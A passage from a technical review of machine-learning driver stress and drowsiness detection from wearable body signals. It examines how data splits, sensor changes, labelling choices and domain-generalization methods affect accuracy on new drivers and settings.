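Platte and colleagues measured how the train-test split affects LSTM scores, though with a phone's magnetic sensor rather than body signals. The networks had to recognise where in an old silver mine a person was walking. The team trained 112 versions under each of three splits. Median precision was 0.992 when windows were split at random, 0.797 when the test phone was not in the training data, and 0.532 when neither the phone nor the person was. Starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256, partly because it removed near-identical windows and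 partly because it left fewer windows for training.

Training on nearly identical windows does not seem to help classifiers with new people. Liu and Ning describe a study on WESAD that held out one person at a time. When the researchers started windows every 30 seconds instead of every quarter of a second, every classifier's F1 score rose by more than 11 percentage points.

A random split can also lead developers to choose the wrong network. Among the 83 LSTMs from Platte and colleagues that scored above 0.95 on random windows, those with higher scores tended to do worse on the new person (rank correlation −0.65).

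Liu and Ning reviewed 22 studies of stress detection from skin conductance. Seven had the same people in the training and test data. Several others separated the people but still leaked information by using test data to choose features or scale the signals. On one emotion dataset, with the same features and classifier, accuracy was 21.6 percentage points higher for people in the training data than for new ones.

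Overlap between windows also makes results look more certain than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* notes that 75% overlap gives about four times as many test windows as no overlap, but not four times as many independent tests. This is also true when the people in the test set are new to the network. The strength of the evidence for a claim about new drivers depends most on the number of people tested. If a network fails badly for one driver in ten, a random sample of four drivers has a 66% chance of including none of the drivers it fails for, while a sample of 30 has a 4% chance.

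### Four drivers on public highways

Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues compared familiar and new drivers in real traffic. They used a Toyota Prius with Level 2 automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. A co-pilot led each driver through 16 scenarios that combined lane changes, different head positions, hands on or off the wheel, periods of inattention and unexpected events. The task was to assign each 30-second window to one of four levels of awareness, from "low-low" to "high-high".

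A wristband recorded skin conductance, the pulse wave, heart rate, skin temperature and movement in three directions. The researchers turned each signal into an image that shows which moments in a time window resemble each other. A convolutional network already trained on a large image collection extracted features from the images, and a small network classified them.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Ranges cover the different choices of training drivers.

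| Tested driver | Trained on own data | On one other driver | On the three others | On own data and two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 50.2–58.4 | 57.6 | 81.9–83.6 |
| 2 | 91.8 | 40.6–46.3 | 45.2 | 82.6–86.3 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 50.9–63.5 | 57.1 | 85.8–91.4 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 48.0–61.4 | 55.1 | 85.6–86.6 |

Personal models averaged 92.68%, while models trained on the other three drivers averaged about 54%. Always predicting a driver's most common level would score 31% to 36%, so the networks learned something that carried over to new drivers.

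Training on more drivers hardly helped. Models trained on one other driver averaged 52%, about two points less than models trained on three. For each of the four drivers, the best model trained on a single other driver did slightly better than the model trained on all three, but a carmaker could not know in advance which earlier driver would best match a new one.

The errors also varied between drivers and states. Recall, the share of windows in a given state that the network recognises, was 96% for driver 3 in the "low-low" state but only 49% for driver 2. In the "high" state it was 26% for driver 2 and 36% for driver 4. A car that relied on this network would miss about half of driver 2's least aware moments, which the average accuracy of 54% does not show.

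The personal figure is probably too high. The researchers assigned 70% of the windows to training at random, so about 91% of test windows had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. They also scaled the images partly by the lowest and highest values of the whole recording, which a car would not know during a drive. Each driver took part in a single intensive session, so the test does not show whether a personal model would still work a week later.

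Training the network on one drive and testing it on another would be fairer. If only one drive is available, researchers can split it into long blocks and, at each boundary, discard the nine windows that overlap the next block.

Another result for driver 1 suggests that the accuracy depends on the setup. When the researchers compared ways of turning signals into images, the method they later adopted reached 70.33% on that driver's validation windows, 17 percentage points below the final test result.

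Overlap does not affect the 54% figure, because the tested driver contributed no training windows. The true advantage of a personal model is therefore probably smaller than the 39-point gap between the two averages, but the study cannot show by how much.

Four people are also too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% confidence interval for accuracy on a new driver runs from 45% to 63%. This interval assumes that the four were a random sample of drivers, which they were not. All were men who already knew the driving software, three of them aged 25 to 29 and one aged 45 to 49.

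It is also unclear how much the network relied on physiological responses. Three of its seven inputs measured wrist movement, and the scenarios varied whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, so the network may have recognised some awareness levels from arm movement.

Finally, the network was convolutional, and a recurrent one might lose a different amount of accuracy on new drivers. Liu and Ning found large differences between network types when they merged five skin-conductance datasets and held out one person at a time. Two convolutional networks labelled almost every window as stressed. The best neural network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads each window forwards and backwards.

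### Familiar and new people in other tests

Accuracy falls similarly for new people when the input is brain signals. *DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used a convolutional network, to detect fatigue from EEG recorded in driving simulators. On a dataset of 23 people with three levels of fatigue, accuracy was 81.89% for people in the training data and 55.55% for new people. On a dataset of 11 people with two levels of fatigue, it was 96.81% and 83.21%.

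The three-level result for new people is weaker than it looks, because a stripped-down version of the network that gave nearly the same answer for every window scored 43.72% on familiar people. Another network, TSception, was second best on familiar people with 79.80% but reached only 42.19% on new people. As in the mine, accuracy on familiar people did not reliably predict accuracy on new people.

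These windows did not overlap, but the familiar-person tests still took training and test windows from the same recordings. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) used a harder test in *Take it Personally*, where they detected intense emotions in the daily lives of 24 people from a smartwatch's pulse signal. For each person, they trained on the first 30% of days, validated on the next 20% and tested on the rest.

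The personal models reached a macro-F1 score of only 0.54, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Models trained on other people scored 0.42 to 0.44. Adding data from the person's own early days raised this to between 0.44 and 0.47, still below guessing. Personal data therefore helped, but far too little to reach the accuracy that Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues report. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since everyday emotions are hard to label and each person supplied only about 128 labelled moments on average.

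How well a network handles new people depends on the task. Kunc and colleagues used the same type of network to tell whether a new person was sitting still or moving, with a score of up to 0.88. Movement probably affects everyone's pulse signal in much the same way, while emotions affect it less and in more varied ways. A network may therefore detect a strong bodily change in a new driver but fail to detect mild stress.

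### Recurrent networks on new drivers

A 2022 comparison found a much smaller drop in performance than the highway study. Researchers recorded brain signals, heart rate and skin conductance from 33 people in a simulator, and trained a two-layer LSTM on these signals to detect whether they were doing a memory task while driving. Accuracy was 88.1% when the test windows came from people in the training data and 85.6% when about a fifth of the people were held out.

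The gap is probably small partly because the researchers scaled the signals against a drive without the task, to reduce differences between people. In the two-driver example, this would remove the difference in resting heart rate. However, they chose the LSTM's settings by its accuracy on the test data, which probably made both figures too high. Two thirds of the data came from drives with the task, so a network that always predicted "task" would be right about 67% of the time.

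Peña and colleagues held out each of their 30 drivers in turn and trained an LSTM on the other 29. It distinguished focused from distracted drivers with an average accuracy of 93.33%. Windows overlapped only with others from the same driver, so the test data could not contain near-copies of training windows.

Other information did leak, because the researchers scaled each feature by its minimum and maximum over all 30 people, including the one held out, and tuned the settings on the same group. The network also received a signal for whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Since the distraction was a word-search game on a mobile device, the network may have detected that people were playing the game more than a bodily sign of distraction.

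Liu and Ning provide a test closer to ordinary driving. One of their five datasets, AffectiveROAD, contains wristband recordings of nine people driving on real roads. They again held out one person at a time and used non-overlapping 30-second windows. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

The bidirectional LSTM scored 0.39 on the road data and 0.76 on WESAD. If both classes are equally common and both kinds of error equally frequent, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 88%. A random forest using summary features scored 0.42 on the road data, so the recurrent network had no advantage there.

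A network in a car may score below even 0.39, because Liu and Ning scaled each recording by its own mean and standard deviation, including the held-out driver's. This scaling removes most of the difference in average skin conductance between people. Since the score was still modest, differences in resting level are probably not the only obstacle, although noisy stress labels could also have lowered it.

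Recurrent networks had no clear advantage with camera data either. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, measured how far drivers' eyes were open and held out each of four drivers in turn. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had a higher average accuracy than either an LSTM or a bidirectional LSTM. Including more than one moment in the input helped, but this benefit did not require a recurrent network.

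Average accuracy across held-out people can hide a driver for whom the network fails. Peña and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of their two physiological groups. Accuracy averaged 94.08% in one group and 89.22% in the other, where poor results for a few people lowered the average. A carmaker would need to know how many such drivers there are and whether they have something in common.

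### Age, sex, skin tone and health

There is little evidence on the effect of age. Wu and colleagues describe a test-track study that used logistic regression to detect drowsiness from the heart signal. The AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 for younger drivers and from 0.86 to 0.94 for older ones. Since the ranges overlap, they do not show that the method works better for either group.

Age and sex may also be poor substitutes for measuring a driver's responses. In the study by Peña and colleagues, the two physiological groups did not correspond to age, sex or driving experience. Separate networks for men and women, or for experienced and novice drivers, performed worse than the network for the better of the two physiological groups. But only 11 of the 30 participants were women, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the sexes.

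*Analysis of Physiological Parameters and Driver Posture for Prevention of Road Accidents* describes a study with a larger and more balanced sample of 100 drivers, evenly spread across age groups and half of them women. The study used heart rate variability to distinguish driving from relaxing in a parked car. Features specific to each person worked better than general ones, but only the general ones could be used for unknown drivers. A sample like this could show whether accuracy differs by age or sex if researchers reported it for each group.

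The driving studies above don't report accuracy by skin tone, medication or heart condition, though there are good reasons to expect all three to cause problems. Darker skin absorbs more of the light that a PPG sensor relies on, which can weaken the signal. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their pulse signals were too poor. They recommend adding a sensor that does not depend on light, such as one for skin conductance.

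They also excluded people with cardiovascular disease or mental health disorders, and warn such people not to use emotion recognition trained on healthy users. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up under stress. A driver taking them could resemble driver C, whose heart rate hardly changes.

An irregular heartbeat makes the intervals between beats vary for reasons unrelated to stress or drowsiness, so a network that relies on heart rate variability could misread it. Cleaning the signal may not help, because a rule like the one in the steering-wheel study by Warnecke and colleagues, which rejected abrupt changes in the interval between beats, could discard much of such a driver's recording. The monitor would then have little heart data for a driver whose health may make monitoring especially useful.

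## Changed devices, driving conditions and labels

A network can also fail on people whose data it was trained on. When engineers move a stress detector from a study into a car, the sensor, the setting, the causes of stress and the rule for labelling minutes as stressed usually change. Because these changes tend to happen together, engineers cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which one to fix.

| Change | Example | Type of shift |
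|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A new skin sensor reads 20% high, so 6 microsiemens means what 5 used to mean | Concept shift, unless engineers convert the readings |
| Setting | High heart rates are more common on the road than in the simulator, but indicate the same state | Covariate shift |
| Cause | Exercise speeds up breathing and a dull road slows it, but both studies call the result fatigue or drowsiness | Concept shift |
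| Labels | One study asks drivers how sleepy they feel, and another watches their eyelids | Concept shift |

Moving from a simulator to the road can also cause concept shift. If real traffic demands more physical effort, a calm driver may have a heart rate that indicated stress in the simulator. New labels can cause concept shift even if the driver and the signal stay the same.

### A new sensor

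In *Stressor Type Matters!*, Prajod, Mahesh and André (2024) investigated which change does the most harm. They used four public datasets and summarised each minute of heartbeats in 22 measures of heart rate variability. They scaled these measures for each person using about five minutes of data recorded while the person was calm, which a car could also collect. Their models were a random forest, a support vector machine and a small feed-forward network.

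In WESAD, participants wore a chest ECG and a pulse-measuring wristband at the same time, so the two sets of signals differ only in the sensor. For people not in the training data, the best F1 score was 0.844 with the ECG and 0.780 with the wristband. Each model was trained and tested on the same sensor, so the gap arose because the wrist signal was less informative, not because a model failed to transfer between sensors.

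Switching between two brands of pulse sensor had little effect on performance. Models trained on WESAD's wristband data scored up to 0.774 on ForDigitStress, a set of mock job interviews recorded with a different sensor at less than half the sampling rate, while models trained on ForDigitStress itself reached 0.814. Models trained on ForDigitStress reached 0.789 on WESAD, slightly more than models trained on WESAD.

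Moving from ECG to pulse data may be harder. Prajod and colleagues report that in earlier work by Mishra and others, models trained on ECG lost 15% to 30% of their performance on pulse data, even though mental arithmetic was the stressor in both datasets. The participants also differed, so the sensor may not explain the whole loss.

These results probably understate the problem for a recurrent network that takes raw signals as input. Every device measures the interval between heartbeats in seconds, but the shape of a pulse wave depends on the sensor and where it is placed. In an earlier comparison of WESAD with an office-work dataset, Prajod and André found that deep networks using raw ECG performed best when trained and tested on the same dataset, but worse than models using heart-rate variability when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

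### A different cause of stress

Transfer worked much less well when the cause of stress changed. WESAD's participants gave a speech and did arithmetic in front of a panel, whereas those in the office-work dataset, SWELL-KW, wrote reports under time pressure or with email interruptions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 | Best F1 of the test dataset's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, pulse | ForDigitStress, job interview | 0.774 | 0.814 |
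| WESAD, pulse | VerBIO, public speaking | 0.904 | 0.949 |
| WESAD, ECG | SWELL-KW, office work | 0.468 | 0.667 |
| SWELL-KW, ECG | WESAD, speech and arithmetic | 0.557 | 0.844 |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that the type of stressor matters most, because models transferred well between datasets in which other people judged the participant. That conclusion depends heavily on SWELL-KW, the only dataset without such judgement. Its participants did not report high stress in any session, including those labelled as stressful, and even models trained and tested on SWELL-KW did poorly. Weak stress or bad labels could explain much of the poor transfer between SWELL-KW and the other datasets.

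Training on both datasets together lowered the best score on WESAD from 0.844 to 0.718. This drop would be expected if similar heartbeats had different labels in the two studies. Heavy traffic differs from both the job interview and office settings of these studies, so a carmaker cannot use the results to choose which dataset to start from.

### Four studies with the same wristband

In *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026) used four datasets recorded with the same model of wristband, which records pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The datasets were WESAD, VerBIO, the road drives of AffectiveRoad, and Campanella, in which 29 people built Lego models, did arithmetic and presented their CVs.

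They trained a convolutional network on 45-second windows of signal and trained several simpler models, including boosted decision trees, on summary features. They first tested each model on new people from its own dataset, then applied it to the other three datasets without retraining. The table's "transferred" columns average the scores of models trained on each of the other three datasets.

| Tested on | Convolutional network, own data | Convolutional network, transferred | Boosted trees, own data | Boosted trees, transferred |
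|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Campanella | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| VerBIO | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| AffectiveRoad | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The study's abstract reports an average drop of 21% in F1 for deep models. That number matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the best transferred convolutional network and the best transferred simpler model on each dataset. The network's F1 fell much further, from 0.78 on its own dataset to 0.43 on the others.

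The 21-point gap also overstates the simpler models' advantage, because it compares one network with the best of five alternatives, chosen after the results were known. Boosted trees had the highest average of the five, only 0.02 above the network's. The network's score fell further mainly because it started higher. However, the network did far worse on the road data than all five, whose averages were between 0.38 and 0.42.

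Even those scores are weak. Calza-Metre and Borzì call their measure macro-F1, but several entries are exactly zero, which would require a model to misclassify every window. The scores are probably F1 for the stressed class alone, which is zero whenever a model never predicts stress. If so, a model that always predicted stress would score about 0.66 on AffectiveRoad, where 49% of the data counts as stressed. The best transferred model scored 0.668, and the convolutional network trained on the road data scored 0.693.

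The network's sharp drop in performance may come partly from its cut-off, the score above which a window counts as stressed. The researchers chose the cut-off separately for each test within a dataset, but fixed it at 0.5 for transfer between datasets. If nearly all the network's scores fell below 0.5, it would label most windows calm, even if it still scored stressed windows higher than calm ones. A new cut-off would then recover much of the lost performance.

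### What retraining recovered

Calza-Metre and Borzì then retrained the later layers of the convolutional network on labelled data from the new dataset, an approach called transfer learning. The average F1 for new people rose from 0.43 to 0.735. Retraining all layers of a small feed-forward network raised the same score from about 0.40 to 0.692.

This recovery took a lot of labelled data. For each test, the researchers retrained the network on everyone in the new dataset except the person they tested. A convolutional network trained from scratch on those same people averaged 0.78, so most of the gain probably came from the new labels rather than from what the network had learned before. On the road data, the retrained network reached at most 0.653, below the 0.693 it reached when trained from scratch.

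Neither this study nor the one by Prajod and colleagues included a recurrent network. The convolutional network is the closest substitute because it also learns directly from the signal and can pick up details specific to one study.

### One recording, two sets of labels

Both studies trained models on WESAD and tested them on VerBIO. Prajod and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.904, but no model in the Torino study scored above 0.478, about what a classifier that always predicted stress would score.

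The two teams labelled the speeches differently. Prajod and colleagues counted every presentation as stressful and every relaxation period as calm. Calza-Metre and Borzì used ratings from four observers and counted a moment of a presentation as stressful only if the combined rating reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A speaker who looked relaxed while presenting was therefore labelled stressed in the first study and calm in the second.

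Besides using different labels, the Torino team scaled the signals with values from the source dataset instead of each person's own calm period, and it used more signals from fewer people. But labels alone can change a dataset a great deal. In AffectiveRoad, an observer on the back seat rated the driver's stress continuously. With a cut-off of 0.4, 79% of the recording counts as stressed, compared with 49% at the 0.75 that Calza-Metre and Borzì chose. Moving the cut-off between these values changes the label for 30% of the data without changing the signals.

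### Self-rated and observed drowsiness

The same problem is worse for drowsiness, because researchers measure it in two different ways. Some ask drivers to rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Others have observers watch a video of the driver's face for signs such as slow blinks and yawns.

Drivers' own ratings of sleepiness and labels based on eye closure can disagree about the same minute. One driver may feel very sleepy but keep both eyes open with effort, while another's eyelids may droop before the driver notices any sleepiness. Timing adds to the disagreement because drivers often give a rating only every five minutes, while a long blink lasts less than a second.

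Suppose a network agrees with drivers' self-ratings in 90% of windows, and observers agree with the same self-ratings in 80%. The network's accuracy against the observers' ratings could then be anywhere from 70%, if its errors all fall in windows where the two labels agree, to 90%, if they all fall where the labels differ. A fall from 90% to 70% would look like a failure to generalise, even though only the labels had changed.

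Researchers can measure this effect by labelling the same drives both ways. Makowski, Prasse and colleagues compared three definitions of drowsiness, including a self-rating, for networks that take eye movements as input (*Detection of Drowsiness and Impending Microsleep from Eye Movements*).

The better label depends on what the car should prevent. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of sleep apnoea, found that accidents were linked to objective drowsiness but not to how sleepy people felt. This favours labels based on observed signs for preventing crashes, though drivers on real roads who feel sleepy may stop to rest before any sign appears.

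### Four datasets of drowsiness

*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compares four datasets that differ in what caused drowsiness or fatigue and how it was labelled. In one, 12 people exercised, and the researchers labelled the two minutes before exercise as normal and the two minutes after as fatigued. In another, 27 drivers followed a monotonous route in a simulator while raters judged their drowsiness from their faces. The other two used the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). One of these included 63 drivers who had slept less than six hours, and the other included 42 drivers who did mental tasks during a simulated automated drive of two and a half hours.

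For each dataset, a logistic regression estimated which features were associated with drowsiness when the other features in the model were held constant. "Higher" means higher values were associated with a greater chance of the drowsy or fatigued label, and a dash means the final model left the feature out.

| Feature | Exercise | Monotony | Short sleep | Mental tasks | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
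| Heart rate | Higher | Higher | Lower | – | Higher |
| Beat-to-beat variability | – | – | – | Higher | Lower |
| Breathing rate | Higher | Lower | – | – | – |
| Depth of breathing | – | Higher | – | – | Lower |
| Lowest skin conductance level | Higher | Lower | – | – | Lower |

The entry for heart rate after short sleep is uncertain because the paper reports a positive estimate with an entirely negative confidence interval. A minus sign is probably missing.

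Wang and colleagues describe four signs as robust: a faster heartbeat, a steadier heartbeat, shallower breathing and lower skin conductance. All four come from the model fitted to the combined data. None kept the same direction in all four separate models, and breathing depth had the opposite direction in the only separate model that included it. Heart rate came closest, with the same direction after exercise and on the monotonous drive.

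Differences in scale may have distorted the combined model. The coefficient for the lowest skin conductance level was 2.97 in the exercise data and −0.0002 in the monotony data, which suggests that the two recordings used different units. A model that combines them can then treat a difference between laboratories as a sign of drowsiness.

The clearest evidence of concept shift is that breathing rate rose after exercise but fell on the dull road. However, a person who has just exercised is tired but not necessarily sleepy, and the exercise dataset involved no driving. A carmaker could reasonably leave that dataset out instead of training one network to handle both conditions.

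The study also found that the odds of a drowsy label were 12 times as high with objective labels as with self-ratings. However, the objective labels came only from the exercise and monotony datasets and the self-ratings only from the other two, so the causes of drowsiness differed as well. The exercise labels also recorded only whether a person had already exercised. The higher odds therefore do not show that observers detect drowsiness better.

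### Driving events of different kinds

Even within one simulator, some events are much easier to detect than others. Avramidis and colleagues applied their drift-controlled comparison, within the stressful phase, to each event separately. The AUROC was 0.785 for the delivery van, 0.736 for the crash and 0.710 for a slow car ahead. For dense fog and sudden braking by other cars, the model did not reliably beat chance.

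The same event can also affect a driver less the second time. In 12 of 14 sessions, the model's stress estimate was lower in the second construction zone than in the first. A driver who passes the same roadworks every morning may therefore show little of the response that a network learned from first encounters.

The signals the model used depended on what it was trained to distinguish. When it learned to separate the stressful phase from the earlier free drive, three slow features (heart rate, skin conductance level and the trend in skin temperature) made up 44% of the total influence on its output. When it learned to find the moments after an event, their share fell to 17.5%, while the combined share of brief skin responses and heart rate range rose from 9.4% to 33.5%. Brief responses seem more likely to carry over to a new drive, because they depend less on how long the driver has been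 sitting in the car.

Avramidis and colleagues tested the model on new people but not on unfamiliar events. They held out one person at a time, but the other participants had experienced the same kinds of event, so the model had trained on crashes before it was tested on one. A direct test would remove every crash from the training data and then measure whether the model detects a crash in a new driver.

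### From the simulator to the road

In *Sleepy driving on the real road and in the simulator*, Hallvig, Anund and colleagues (2013) had ten people drive on a real road and in a simulator that copied it, by day and by night. The drivers were sleepier in the simulator, according to their own ratings, their brain signals and their eye movements. Night driving increased sleepiness similarly in both.

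Fors, Ahlstrom and Anund found much the same with 16 drivers on a motorway. KSS ratings were higher and blinks longer in the simulator, but both changed over the drive as they did on the road. The drivers also found the simulator more boring.

A network that tracks changes within a drive may therefore transfer better than one with a fixed threshold. Group averages cannot show which kind of shift occurs between the two settings. If drowsiness looks the same in both but is more common in the simulator, only the class frequencies change, and a new alarm threshold could correct for that. If blinks are longer in the simulator even at the same level of sleepiness, it is a concept shift.

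Driving behaviour differed more between the simulator and the real road. At night, drivers wandered more within the lane in the simulator, while on the real road they slowed down and moved to the left. A monitor that combines body signals with steering data could lose accuracy on the road because of the steering data.

These studies compared people's responses and did not transfer a trained model. No published study appears to have trained a network on body signals from a simulator alone and then tested it on the road. *Driver sleepiness detection with deep neural networks using electrophysiological data* (2021) combined convolutional layers with an LSTM and used brain and eye signals from 269 drivers, some on Swedish roads and some in a simulator. Data like these would allow the test, but a combined score for both settings does not show how well a network trained in a simulator works on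 the road.

### Seasons and cabin temperature

In the simulator study by Avramidis and colleagues, skin temperature at the nose tip alone achieved an AUROC of 0.651, almost as high as the 0.661 for all the body signals together. But skin temperature also depends strongly on the surrounding air, so a car heater could change the model's most useful input while the driver stays calm.

None of the stress and drowsiness studies above compared seasons or varied the cabin temperature. The Torino team kept only each driver's first session from AffectiveRoad, so its road results do not show whether a model still works for the same driver on another day.

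Part of this gap would be easy to fill. Engineers could seat a calm person in a parked car, warm the cabin from 18 to 28°C and count the stress alarms. A few alarms could be correct, since the heat might make some people uncomfortable, but a sharp rise at temperatures the person finds pleasant would suggest a network error. Repeating the same drives in winter and summer would take longer but also show the effects of clothing, dry skin and ageing sensors.

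## Training and adapting for new drivers and conditions

Engineers can prepare a network for unfamiliar drivers before the car is sold, adjust it once a driver is in the seat, or do both. The methods differ most in what they need from the new driver.

| The new driver supplies | Method | Main difficulty in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalization: training on several data sources so that the network works on an unseen one | The sources differ in their labels as well as their people |
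| Unlabelled signals | Adversarial training that includes those signals, or test-time adaptation | No correct answers to check the changes against |
| A recording at rest | Normalization to a personal baseline | The driver may already be tired |
| Labelled drives | Fine-tuning | Labels are scarce |

*MuMTAffect* (2025), a study of emotion recognition from body signals, lists most of these as options for new users but leaves the comparison for future work.

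### Hiding the source from the network

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove whatever reveals which person or dataset a window came from. A feature extractor, which can be a recurrent network, turns the window into a list of numbers. One classifier uses these numbers to predict the driver's state, and a second, the domain classifier, uses them to guess the source. The domain classifier learns to guess well, while the extractor learns to make it fail without spoiling the prediction of the driver's state. The extractor therefore minimises

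L = L_state − λ L_source

where the two terms on the right are the errors of the two classifiers and λ sets how much weight the source gets. For drivers A and B from the earlier example, the absolute heart rate gives away who is driving, but the rise under stress hardly does, so the extractor has a reason to keep the rise and drop the level.

Suppose a small increase in one of the extractor's weights would lower the state error by 0.3 and the source error by 0.2. With λ = 1, the combined loss falls by 0.1, so training increases the weight. With λ = 2, the loss rises by 0.1, so training decreases the weight, even though this makes the state prediction worse. Too large a λ can therefore remove information that is useful for predicting the state because that information also identifies the driver.

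*Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues, 2019) applied domain-adversarial training to a network with LSTM and GRU layers. The network used five seconds of head movements, gaze and road context to predict whether a driver was about to turn, change lanes or go straight. Half of each training batch came from labelled drives by other people and half from unlabelled recordings of the new driver, so this version needs data from that driver. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

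| Training | New driver, real cars | New drivers in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | 68.1 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, after ordinary training on the labelled drives | 76.8 | 62.7 |

The real-car scores are averages over six drivers. The network scored 91.3 when the same drivers appeared in the training and test data, so adaptation recovered a little over half of the drop in score on new drivers. Tonutti and colleagues found that a λ of about 1 worked best in these experiments. Scores may be somewhat lower for a driver whose data were not used to tune λ.

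Body signals are probably a harder case because people's hearts and skin respond to stress in more varied ways, whereas nearly everyone looks towards a mirror before changing lanes.

Matching a new driver's features to the training data also causes errors if stress is rarer in the new recordings. Suppose half of the training windows are stressed, but only 5% of the new driver's are. If the extractor gives both sets of features the same distribution, the classifier flags about half of the new driver's windows as stressed, as it does in training. At least 45% of its answers for the new driver are wrong.

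### Little gain over ordinary training

Engineers can also apply adversarial training only between the sources they already have, which requires no data from the new driver. In 2022, there was little evidence that this or other forms of domain generalization helped with time series. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all sources. Five of its real-world tasks tested a network on an unseen source: sleep stages from EEG on a new machine or in a new age group, imagined movements recorded by another laboratory, sign language from a new signer, and physical activity measured by a new device.

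Ordinary training averaged 66.4% accuracy on these tasks. The best of eight alternatives reached 67.6%, and the other seven did worse than ordinary training. One of those seven, VREx, which penalizes differences in the network's error between training sources, averaged 59.6%.

How researchers choose the final model can matter more than the training method. A carmaker has to choose settings by testing on known sources. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues instead chose settings using results on the unseen source, the average for ordinary training rose to 68.3%, a bigger gain than the best method had achieved.

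The effect was extreme in their artificial datasets. In one, a low-frequency pattern matched the correct answer 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test, while a high-frequency pattern matched it 75% of the time throughout. A network should rely on the high-frequency pattern, but the low-frequency one is more accurate in training. When the researchers chose models by their performance on the training sources, every method scored about 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose by performance on the test source, VREx scored 63.7%. Training with VREx could therefore produce a network that used the more reliable pattern, but the researchers couldn't tell from the training data which network did.

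### DrowsyDG-Phys

*DrowsyDG-Phys* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied domain generalization to signals a car could measure. Its network takes in four seconds of ECG, skin conductance and breathing, all at 100 samples a second, and the frequency spectrum of each signal. The network is a transformer, which compares all moments in the window with one another instead of carrying a hidden state forward. It also compares each signal with the other two.

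Three losses shape the training. The classification loss limits the influence of doubtful labels. If p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. For q = 0.5, a label with a probability of 0.01 costs 1.8, compared with 4.6 under the usual logarithmic loss. Above a set threshold, the window no longer affects training at all. This suits self-rated sleepiness, where some labels are wrong, but it can also discard correct labels from drivers who show drowsiness in an unusual way.

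The centralization loss pulls the features of all drowsy windows in a batch towards their average, does the same for awake windows, and pushes the two averages apart, regardless of which dataset each window came from. The contrastive loss uses copies of each window shifted by up to a second. It rewards the network for giving similar features to windows with the same label, including shifted copies, and different features to windows with different labels. The idea is that a driver's state hardly changes within a second, so a small shift should not change the network's prediction.

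Three of the four datasets are those described earlier, in which drivers had slept little, done mental tasks or followed a monotonous route. For the fourth, Wang and colleagues recorded 60 people, half of them women, during 90 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. They assigned each person to one of three temperatures and one of two carbon dioxide levels that might occur with fresh or recirculated air. Participants watched a documentary, took over the driving five times and rated their sleepiness after each takeover. Ratings of 7 or more counted as drowsy, ratings below 6 counted as awake, and ratings of 6 were left out. The study does not break down accuracy by temperature, so it does not show whether a warm cabin makes the network less accurate.

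Wang and colleagues trained their new network on 60% of the people in a dataset and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy averaged 88.4% over the four datasets, compared with 75.6% for a GRU. In a harder test, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Constant answer" is roughly the accuracy from always giving the more common label, and the last four columns all use the new network.

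| Unseen dataset | Constant answer | GRU | Ordinary training | Adversarial | VREx | Three new losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin air | 50.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Short sleep | 51.2 | 58.1 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Mental tasks | 64.5 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Monotony | 75.6 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Average | 60.3 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |

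The abstract gives the last average as 78.5%. On the monotony data, labeling every window drowsy would have beaten the GRU and scored only about six points below the new method. The new method also wrongly labeled 43% of the awake windows there as drowsy.

Adversarial training did slightly worse on average than ordinary training, mostly because of the short-sleep data. Each dataset had its own cause of drowsiness, and the share of drowsy windows ranged from about 36% to 76%. Removing what identifies a dataset, as adversarial training tries to do, could therefore also remove signs of drowsiness. VREx was the best existing method here despite being the weakest in WOODS, so rankings on one collection of datasets do not reliably predict rankings on another.

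Wang and colleagues also ran ablations in which they left out some of the losses. The new classification loss alone raised the average from 71.3% to 76.0%, as much as VREx did. The contrastive loss alone gave 73.9% and the centralization loss alone 73.6%. Reducing the influence of doubtful labels therefore helped more than either loss meant to make the features alike, which fits the earlier evidence that labels cause much of the difficulty in moving between datasets.

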